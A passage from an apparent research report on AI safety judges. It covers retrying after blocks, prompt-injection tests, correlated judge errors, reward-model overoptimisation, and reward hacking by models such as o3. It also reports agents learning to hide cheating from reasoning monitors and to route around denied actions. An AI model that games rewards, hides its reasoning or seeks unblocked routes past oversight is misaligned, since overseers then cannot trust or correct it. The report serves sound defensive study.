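These calculations treat the agent's proposals as a fixed list, but an agent can react to a block. Ray proved that recordings of an agent working without a judge, together with the judge's scores for the recorded actions, may not be enough to predict how well the judge will work in use.

The proof compares two agents that behave identically as long as nobody blocks them. After a block, one stops safely, while the other proposes something new that may be dangerous. The second agent needs further blocks, and some of those will stop safe actions. Because the recordings contain no blocks, they are the same for both agents, so the operator cannot use them to tell which agent it has.

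Another of Ray's examples shows how large the error can be. An agent's first proposal looks alarming 40% of the time. Of the alarming proposals, 80% are dangerous, as are 20% of the others. With no judge, 44% of tasks end in harm. In the recordings, a judge that blocks every alarming proposal appears to reduce this to 12%. In use, however, the agent tries again after each block. Its second proposal does not look alarming but is dangerous 60% of the time, so 36% of tasks end in harm.

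A judge that keeps a record of its earlier blocks can apply a stricter standard to the second proposal. In this model, if at most 5% of tasks are allowed to end in harm, the best policy with memory blocks an average of 0.55 safe proposals per task, compared with 1.14 for the best policy that uses only fixed thresholds.

Ray also ran a small language model as an agent on AgentDojo, the test with planted instructions, both with and without a judge.

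| | No judge | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict judge clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking most of the agent's work. In one group of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a judge, yet the strict judge cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

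In a further experiment, Ray matched 389 runs with the same tasks and attacks. The strict judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another five succeeded only when the judge was present. For the lenient judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the additional successful attacks to the agent taking a different path after a block. Some may instead reflect ordinary variation between runs, but either way an operator needs to test a judge with a live agent that can respond to it.

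### Adding more judges

If one judge misses too many dangerous actions, an operator can add others and block any action that at least one of them flags. Suppose three judges each miss 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly block 0.4% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, only about 0.5% of dangerous actions (0.17<sup>3</sup>) would get past all three, and about 1.2% of safe actions would be blocked. But if all three miss exactly the same actions, the joint miss rate stays at 17%.

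For two judges with the same miss rate *m*, the joint miss rate is

*m*<sup>2</sup> + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

where φ is the correlation between their misses, with 0 for no correlation and 1 for identical misses. At a miss rate of 17%, the pair misses 2.9% of dangerous actions when φ is 0, 8.5% when it is 0.4, and 11.4% when it is 0.6.

Adding judges stops helping once the remaining dangers are ones that none of them can recognise. Suppose 10% of dangerous actions fool every judge, and each judge independently misses 7.8% of the rest. Each judge alone misses 17%, three together miss just over 10%, and even a hundred miss at least 10%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a similar model of correlated errors, in which one shared factor affects every language model and each also has its own random variation.

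Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies, so choosing the best model from each company may add less diversity than it seems to.

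Voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the right answer often lost the vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. The number of effective votes in a panel of *k* judges is

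*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is now the average correlation between the errors of each pair. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.2 effective votes, and no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, although Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel.

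Those tests did not involve safety verdicts, and some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. But models also share errors when they act as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, the commercial judge that Lee and colleagues used as a training signal, on grading work such as essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the thresholds with hindsight.

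Medical tests of language models suggest that they also make the same mistakes when the stakes are high. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) examined panels of three models and found that all three gave the same wrong answer in many of their high-risk errors. Unanimous approval from several judges is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if their errors were independent.

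Some combinations do help. Cunningham and colleagues used a low-compute classifier to clear requests that were almost certainly harmless and sent the rest to a stronger one. At some settings, the pair did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two made different errors, so the first classifier cleared many harmless requests that the stronger one would have blocked, but few dangerous ones. They caution that the gain may not hold under deliberate attack.

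Giving judges different evidence may help more than using different models. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that judges of payments were fooled together when they read the same record. Requiring approvals based on at least two separate records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at the same level of safety. This fits the Neyman–Pearson result, since a new record adds information, unlike another reader of the old one.

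### Referring cases to a person

Human reviewers also miss dangerous actions, and the benefit of asking one depends on which actions they see. In the example with 100,000 actions, suppose the system sends the 483 flagged actions to a person instead of blocking them. The person can approve the 400 safe ones, but may also approve some of the 83 dangerous ones, and never sees the 17 that the judge missed. A reviewer who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the paid testers in Anthropic's August study, would catch 11 of the 83. Then 89 of the 100 dangerous actions would go ahead, compared with 17 if the system blocked everything the judge flagged. Even a more careful reviewer would make the system safer than outright blocking only if they also saw actions the judge would have approved.

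Models' errors seem to resemble each other more than they resemble people's errors. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four models on detecting AI-generated images presented as legal evidence. Across the images, the correlation in correctness was 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a smaller gap on tasks closer to a safety judge's work, such as recognising unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour. Error correlations were 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models. If two reviewers each miss 17% of cases, a person and a model would both miss 8.7%, and two models would both miss 11.4%. If the reviewers' errors were independent, both would miss only 2.9%. A human reviewer would therefore help more than a second model, but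 much less than if errors were independent.

Some cases are hard for both people and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast-cancer screening, where AI also struggles with the lesions that radiologists find difficult. Anthropic's August figures show the same tendency for dangerous commands. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

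Even when people and models make different mistakes, a system needs a way to tell which to trust in each case. On the 3,957 questions Shi and colleagues used, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. A perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right 78.0% of the time. But across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–model pairing, even the best selection rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the more accurate of the two.

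People's errors were more like the model's when they saw its suggestions. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people answered 36.7% correctly without help, but only 20.6% when they chose from Sonnet's list of candidate answers. On detailed unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop, but it is a reason to let reviewers form their own view before they see the judge's verdict.

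The number of referrals also matters because reviewers can develop approval fatigue. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the judge referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead. When it referred 64% of the actions and approved the rest itself, 42% of the dangerous ones did. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real people. An operator would have to measure it to know how many cases a reviewer can handle before further referrals make the system less safe.

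## Agents that are optimised for the judge's approval

When an agent proposes unsafe actions more often, a larger share of the actions its judge approves are unsafe, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's March tests. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, the judge approves about 1.7 of them and 986 safe ones, so 0.17% of the approved actions are unsafe. If 500 are unsafe, it approves 85 of them and 498 safe ones, and the unsafe share rises to about 15%.

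In that example, the agent has learned nothing about the judge. If it learns which unsafe actions the judge approves, the miss rate goes up too.

| Unsafe share of proposals | Unsafe share of approved actions, 17% miss rate | Unsafe share of approved actions, 60% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 15% | 38% |
| 90% | 61% | 84% |

A helpful agent that ignores the judge might belong in the top row. Training the agent on the judge's verdicts, or searching for plans that the judge approves, can raise both the unsafe share and the miss rate, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

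### What selection does to a score

A simple model shows why high scores become less trustworthy under selection. Each plan has a true value *V*, and the judge's score is that value plus an error *E*. Both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero, and the error is unrelated to the value. For a plan with score *s*, the expected true value is

*s* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*))

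where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. If that share is one half, a plan with a score of 6 has an expected true value of 3, and the other three points are error.

Now a planner generates many plans and keeps the one with the highest score. The results below are for both variances equal to 1.

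| Plans considered | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

More search still finds better plans, but the judge overrates the winner by a growing margin. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. An operator who knew the two variances could correct for it here by halving every score. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, object that the correction is only as good as the estimates it uses, and that a very wide search will tend to find the places where those estimates are wrong.

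The result changes if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose that doubling the size of an error makes it eight times rarer, while true values still follow the normal distribution. A plan with a true value of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than an average plan, but an error of 10 is only eight times rarer than an error of 5. So a score of 10 almost always belongs to an ordinary plan that the judge has badly overrated. The expected true value at that score is about 0.3, compared with 5 when errors are normally distributed, and it falls towards zero as the score rises.

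Only measurement can show which case describes real judges. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the extreme scores of several models that rate chatbot answers and found them consistent with the milder case. They caution that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as many quantities in the world are. Both calculations assume that errors are unrelated to value. That assumption fails if plans get high scores because they hide their harm, and the top-scoring plans could then be worse than a plan picked at random.

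### An early measurement

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which are judges trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

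They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to train the language model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method moved the probabilities of different answers from the original model's. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is approximately ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

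With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and then declines, while the proxy's score keeps improving. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

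Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the original model than best-of-n did to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A limit on KL divergence that suits one method can therefore be wrong for the other. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The models were small by present standards, a model stood in for the human, and the scores measured general quality, not safety. But nothing in the proxy's curve marked the point where the gold score began to fall, which is why a developer who sees only the judge's score cannot tell when to stop optimising.

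### Reward hacking in frontier models

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, and in eight of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggests that the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because the agent could read the scoring program. When METR described the behaviour to o3 and asked whether it matched what the user wanted, o3 answered no all ten times, so ignorance of the user's wishes does not explain the cheating.

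Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to make cheating unmistakable. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a program that followed the instructions could not pass. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. It would cheat much less often on ordinary work, where passing doesn't require cheating.

A model that learns to exploit its scorer can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in tests that had nothing to do with earning a score. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.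 Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of agent it was from how it earned its rewards, and the new instructions changed what it learned.

In most of these cases the scorer was a program that ran tests, which is cruder than a language model reading a safety policy. When Lee and colleagues used a safety judge as the reward, the result was milder, since even the harm the judge missed became less common.

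*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes how repeatedly penalising an agent for misbehaviour could go wrong. Each penalty discourages whatever the developers caught, which may make the agent better at avoiding detection instead of better behaved. If so, each round leaves a more patient or less visible form of the same strategy, until the developers see no misbehaviour at all. This is an argument, not a measured result, and a penalty can also teach an agent to stop misbehaving. An operator who sees the number of blocks fall to zero cannot tell from that number whether the agent has stopped misbehaving or learned to avoid detection.

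### An agent that wants high ratings

Reward hacking arises in training, whatever the developers intended the agent to want. Developers could also build an agent whose *intended* aim is a high rating. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that nobody should, in the essay with Baker and in a sequel, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*.

Turner criticises grader-optimisation, a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them, for instance by how many diamonds each plan would produce. Developers usually hope to build a good enough grader and then get the actor to seek high grades. Turner objects that success at the second step creates the problem, because an actor that seeks high grades is not seeking diamonds. It would favour a plan that produces no diamonds if the grader predicted an enormous number from it.

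Turner and Baker illustrate this with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about plans that she *would rate* as hard work and good behaviour. At first the two versions of the boy act alike. As the second boy gets to know his mother better, he learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher. So he shifts a little effort from schoolwork to being near the teacher. If he became far more intelligent than his mother, he might find some meaningless act that she would rate a million times higher than any amount of work. The first boy might make mistakes too, but he has no reason to look for ways to mislead her.

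Turner's argument doesn't apply to every use of grades in training, because an agent that developers reward for touching a diamond may come to want diamonds rather than rewards. It also doesn't require the actor to tamper with the grader, which could be an imaginary expert. Nor does it apply to everyone who compares options. Someone whose only goal in life was to find the plan they would rate as most fun would be a grader-optimiser, but someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not.

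The argument also applies to simple goals. Turner and Baker think a superintelligent actor would exploit a grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry just as it would exploit one for human welfare. If they are right, the progress Barnett described in how well models judge ordinary moral questions doesn't address this difficulty. A judge can understand very well what a good rescue looks like and still overrate one strange plan among billions, and the actor can exploit the judge if its search finds that plan.

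Critics of this design find the obvious fixes inadequate. Making the grader smarter along with the actor relies on plans being easier to check than to produce, but that advantage may disappear when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. Penalising the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses requires a second judge to evaluate the actor's thoughts, and that judge may also have weaknesses. Accepting any plan that scores above a high threshold, instead of only the best one, does not settle how many bad plans would pass. Turner estimates about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% if the grader is reasonably smarter.

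Those numbers are one researcher's judgement, and Turner concedes that some cases are much easier. If the grader gives a high rating only to a short list of plans that people wrote, the agent has nothing to exploit. A small set of possible actions also helps. The judge has ten options to assess if the agent chooses one of ten commands, but 10<sup>20</sup> if it chooses a sequence of 20 such commands. Christiano's approval-directed agents search only over single actions, but Turner expects trouble even there once an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English. Many of the actions that today's safety judges check, such as shell commands and emails, are at least that expressive.

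### The replies

Several alignment researchers replied in the comments on the essays. Rohin Shah agreed that the argument matters for designs that search a large space of plans for the highest rating, but asked what the alternative was and why it would be safer. Nearly all the proposals Shah considered promising get information about what is good from people, and in each, the process that turns this information into the AI's plans can go slightly wrong. For example, the mother who tries to make her son value hard work might instead teach him to value difficult challenges, so that he signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades collapse.

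Shah also described how this could happen in training. A developer rewards an agent for making diamonds, but a few times mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones. The agent comes to value pictures of diamonds. A powerful agent with that goal fills the world with pictures, even though it isn't trying to fool anyone. On this view, instilling values directly faces a difficulty matching the one in grader-optimisation, and a fair comparison has to count both.

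Turner answered that errors in an agent's values are less dangerous than errors in a grader. A person can love their family without a perfect concept of love, and someone who loses a few of the habits that make up their liking for candy will still like candy. Such values guide the agent's search, so the agent isn't searching for ways to exploit their errors, and an agent that can reflect will avoid thoughts that would trick it into betraying its values. A grader, in contrast, has to withstand the worst plan the actor can find. Shah agreed that values needn't be perfect but thought a grader needn't be either, as long as it is robust enough that the particular agent it grades cannot exploit its remaining errors.

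Another commenter suggested that grader-optimisation must be harder, since it has the ordinary difficulty of specifying the goal plus a gap between diamonds and ratings of diamonds. Shah replied that the size of the gaps matters more than their number, and that whatever solves one would probably solve most of the other. Ratings also have the advantage that nobody has to specify in advance everything they care about.

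Steven Byrnes thought Turner's AI seemed free of conflict only because the description left out the programmer. Both want diamonds, but when they understand diamonds differently, the AI sees a brilliant way to make them where the programmer sees an exploit. Byrnes also suspected that Turner's real target was simple graders that never learn. After they talked, Turner attributed part of the disagreement to unclear writing and added a clarification that the term covers only agents that pursue the grader's output as their main or only goal.

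Paul Christiano replied that generating plans and picking the best is a useful method that developers are likely to use, or that agents may learn without anyone intending it. He argued that declining to build such systems helps only if planning is not very useful or if everyone can be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise, somebody has to work out how to get the benefits of planning safely. Turner agreed that agents will plan but denied that planning requires them to aim for a high rating.

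Wei Dai, another commenter, gave the example of charitable funders. Some applicants exaggerate to win their approval, but funders learn to check proposals more carefully instead of concluding that funding is hopeless. Turner agreed that funders should check carefully, because applicants who want money already exist, but said that nobody designing a charity from scratch would fill it with staff whose only aim was to impress the funders.

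Neither side ran experiments, and Turner's account of how an agent could hold values directly is openly speculative. Later findings on reward hacking give Shah some support. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not ask their model to pursue high scores as a goal, yet a flawed scorer still worsened its dispositions. But Turner's argument remains strong against a scheme in which the agent's only reason to act safely is the judge's approval. The replies point to other designs with comparable problems, but do not show that a judge can withstand a more capable agent that is looking for its errors.

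### When one plan is blocked

An agent can run into the judge's errors without seeking the judge's approval, simply by pursuing something that the judge sometimes forbids. If somebody forbids the plan that a search has settled on, the search tends to move to the best plan still available, which is usually the most similar one that the prohibition doesn't cover. Yudkowsky named this pattern *nearest unblocked strategy*.

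Suppose an agent's goal is to free as much space as possible on a shared server, and it ranks three plans.

| Plan | Space freed | Harm to colleagues | Covered by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all old branches with the standard command | 100 GB | Severe | Yes |
| Remove the same data by another route | 99 GB | Severe | No |
| Delete only the user's own finished branches | 30 GB | None | No |

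With the first plan forbidden, the agent takes the second, because it loses only one gigabyte by switching, so the rule changes the method without preventing the harm. A rule against the outcome itself, the loss of colleagues' work, would lead the agent to the third plan, but the judge would have to recognise that loss in whatever form the agent caused it. Adding one rule after another also removes the methods that people understand, so the remaining harmful plans are increasingly ones that nobody thought of.

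The agents in AmPermBench showed a mild version of this when they edited project records instead of running the usual command. Ordinary persistence was enough to produce this behaviour, and the agents showed no sign of deliberate evasion.

Retrying after a denial can have the same effect, depending on how the agent uses what it learns. The agent can learn from a denial and the reason for it both what the user permits and what the judge notices. An agent that wants to help the user will mostly use the information about what the user permits. In OpenAI's sample of seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue after four. An agent that cares only about finishing the task learns more precisely what it has to get around.

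Retrying makes an agent more likely to get an unsafe action past the judge, even if it learns nothing from being blocked. If the judge misses 17% of unsafe actions and the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%. A judge's miss rate on single actions therefore understates its miss rate on goals that an agent can attempt repeatedly. In Ray's experiments, some attacks succeeded only when a judge was present, which suggests that blocking an action can sometimes lead an agent to do something worse.

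Both auto mode and Auto-review instruct the agent not to pursue the denied result by another route, and both stop or escalate after several denials. An agent may ignore the instruction, but the limit on denials works on any agent, although only after it has made several attempts. A judge that keeps a record of what it denied, and checks whether the next proposal would bring about the same result, addresses the problem more directly, provided it can recognise that result.

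The agent's model doesn't change during a session, so whatever the agent learns from a denial is lost when the session ends. But if developers later train the model on successful sessions, including those where the judge approved an action only on the third attempt, they reward it for searching for a version that the judge will approve.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the danger comes from searching too hard, one remedy is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. Developers commonly do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the agent's new *policy* (its way of choosing actions) and an earlier one. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the penalty acted much like stopping the training early. It kept the agent from moving far enough for the gold score to collapse, but for a given divergence from the earlier policy,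 the gold score was no better than without the penalty.

The penalty also measures how far the policy moves on average, so it guards poorly against rare disasters. Suppose the trusted policy would take some catastrophic action once in a billion cases. A new policy that takes it once in 100, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 from the old one. Picking the best of ten answers produces a divergence about nine times as large. If the judge mistakenly gives the catastrophic action an enormous score, the penalty will be too small to offset it. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that when a judge's errors are heavy-tailed, an agent can reach an arbitrarily high score with a small penalty while being no more useful than the original model. When the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, loosening the penalty does make the agent more useful.

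*Quantilisation*, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed, limits rare disasters more strictly. The agent samples actions from the trusted policy, ranks them by the judge's score, and picks at random from, say, the top 1% instead of taking the best one. No action can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. A catastrophe that had a one-in-a-billion chance now has at most a one-in-ten-million chance, however badly the judge overrates it. But the agent can never be much better than the top 1% of what the trusted policy already does. Turner and Baker ask which policy would be both safe enough and capable enough to serve as the starting point. A policy based on what competent people do is a plausible answer for routine office and coding work, but nobody has such a policy for tasks that no person can do.

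### Keeping the judge out of training

Another remedy is to use one judge for training and another to check actions in deployment. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper supplies the training signal, or when the system understands its situation well enough to know about the helper. Exploitation is less likely when the system is pursuing something largely independent of the helper's output.

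*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports an OpenAI experiment in which a model monitored the written reasoning of a more capable agent that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. While the agent had no incentive to satisfy the monitor, the monitor caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it could see only the agent's actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the agent's reward. This reduced the cheating at first, but with enough training the agent learned to cheat without revealing its intentions in its reasoning, which made the monitor much less useful. The researchers recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on an agent's reasoning, even though that means accepting more visible misbehaviour.

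Leaving a run-time judge out of the reward is not enough to keep it separate from training. If developers train 20 versions of an agent and release the one that the run-time judge blocks least, they have done best-of-20 sampling on that judge. This selection is weaker than reinforcement learning, but it repeats with every release. Different judges also share many errors, so an agent that has learned to exploit the training judge may be able to exploit some of the run-time judge's errors without having been trained against it. A judge that never contributes to training also has a limitation, because it can block bad behaviour but cannot make the agent attempt it less often.

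### Rating each action by its foreseeable value

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes what the training rewards. Its authors include David Lindner of Google DeepMind and Rohin Shah, according to Filan's (2025) interview with Lindner. Shah had asked, in his reply to Turner, what the alternative was. The method targets reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action is useful only because it makes a later exploit possible.

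In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows. If the rewards at successive steps are *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> and so on, training reinforces the first action according to their sum. Setting up an exploit at step one therefore pays if it brings a large reward at step three, even if nobody understands why. MONA reinforces the first action according to

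*r*<sub>1</sub> + *A*(first action)

where *A* is a judge's rating of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, because later rewards do not count. The approval is far-sighted, because the judge considers the future when it rates the action. An agent can still learn to make careful preparations, provided that the judge can see why they are worthwhile.

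In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed. If thorough tests led to a pass 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time, ordinary training would favour trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step might be rated 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones, and the later pass would add nothing, so training would favour thorough tests. In the actual experiment, the model trained with MONA did not learn to write undemanding tests, while the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did, and its reward went up as its programs got worse.

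In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to decide on them. The reward reflected a record of past decisions biased by applicants' nationality, which the summaries were supposed to leave out. After ordinary training, the model passed this information along in a disguised form, and MONA again prevented this. The third test was a small grid world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to deliver one box, and a camera was meant to end the task after that. An ordinary agent learned to interfere with the camera first and then collect rewards for more boxes. The MONA agent delivered one box and stopped, because interfering with the camera earned no approval and the additional rewards came too late to count.

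In each of these cases, the judge only had to find no merit in the preparation for the hack, and did not have to detect the hack itself. This is much easier than in grader-optimisation, where the judge has to recognise a harmful plan that the agent has designed to look good. The training also avoids the ratchet, because it never penalises an agent for getting caught.

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy if the judge fails to foresee its value. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. A program that learned only from their ratings of each move would have been unlikely to learn it. Where ordinary training finds better methods than people know, MONA loses some of that improvement. Developers also need someone or something to rate individual steps, which takes more effort than checking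 a final result. They could recover some of the lost improvement by giving the judge better tools for predicting consequences, or by letting it learn from outcomes over time. But if the ratings depend on how the agent's own actions turned out, the incentive to set up an exploit returns.

MONA also does not stop training from reinforcing a single action that misleads the judge by itself. Longer actions leave more room for such exploits. If a developer lets the agent submit a whole program as one step, that step contains most of the plan that would otherwise be spread over several. The experiments used two-step tasks or a small grid, and the researchers had anticipated the exploits. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but much weaker evidence of how much ability a developer would have to give up on long, open-ended work, where the pressure to reward final results is greatest.

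## What no judge can decide

Clearer rules, more information and better training can make a judge more accurate, but not perfect. Even a judge with every rule, the full text of every program it checked and no time limit could not correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. This matters because many actions that safety judges check, such as shell scripts, are programs.

### The halting problem

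Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts from 1 to 10 stops, while a program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 0 never does. The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

The proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. Call it H. Given the text of a program and an input, H always produces the right answer in a finite time. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and does two things:

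1. It uses H to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If the answer is "stops", D runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

If a program stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop. But a program that is still running after a million steps might stop at the next one. Proofs can't settle every such case either. Suppose every program that runs forever had a finite, machine-checkable proof that it does. A computer could then run any program while searching for such a proof. Eventually, either the program would stop or the search would find a proof, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

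### From halting to safety

For any program and input, we can write a second program that runs the first on that input in isolation. If the first program stops, the second deletes every branch on the shared server.

- If the puzzle has a solution, the program eventually deletes the branches, so it is unsafe.
- If the puzzle has no solution, the program works on it forever and never reaches the deletion, so it is safe.

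A judge that correctly sorted all programs of this form would reveal which puzzles have solutions, which would solve the halting problem, so no such judge can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that their proof rules out only a judge that works for arbitrary programs. A judge can still be right about many particular programs.

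There are short programs that no one today can judge safe or unsafe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved. Mathematicians have ruled out counterexamples below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so running the program for a while can't show whether it is safe. It passed every test Pérez-Acle gave it, up to a million steps.

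The argument applies to any forbidden act. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends it to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The original theorem concerns the results that programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates it for actions, since a program can do harm without returning a result.

Their proof reuses the puzzle. Any given rule must either permit or forbid a program that never does anything visible. Suppose the rule permits it and forbids some other program. A third program could work silently on a puzzle and behave like the forbidden program once it finds a solution. The rule permits this third program if the puzzle has no solution and forbids it if there is one, so sorting such programs correctly would again solve the halting problem. If the rule forbids the silent program, the same argument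 works in reverse.

This limit does not apply to properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. A judge can also search a script for a banned phrase without error, but safety depends on what the script does.

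A judge that is itself a language model faces the same limit. Amer and colleagues prove that if an agent can produce any text, and no procedure can decide for every text whether it breaks the rule, then every judge is wrong about infinitely many outputs. A judge that catches every harmful output must also block infinitely many harmless ones. Adding randomness doesn't help, because any randomized judge is wrong at least half the time on some output.

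### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

A judge that checks each operation as it happens avoids much of this difficulty. It can let the puzzle program run indefinitely and block the deletion if the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a judge can enforce a ban on a named set of actions without misses or false blocks, as long as it observes every action and can stop any of them.

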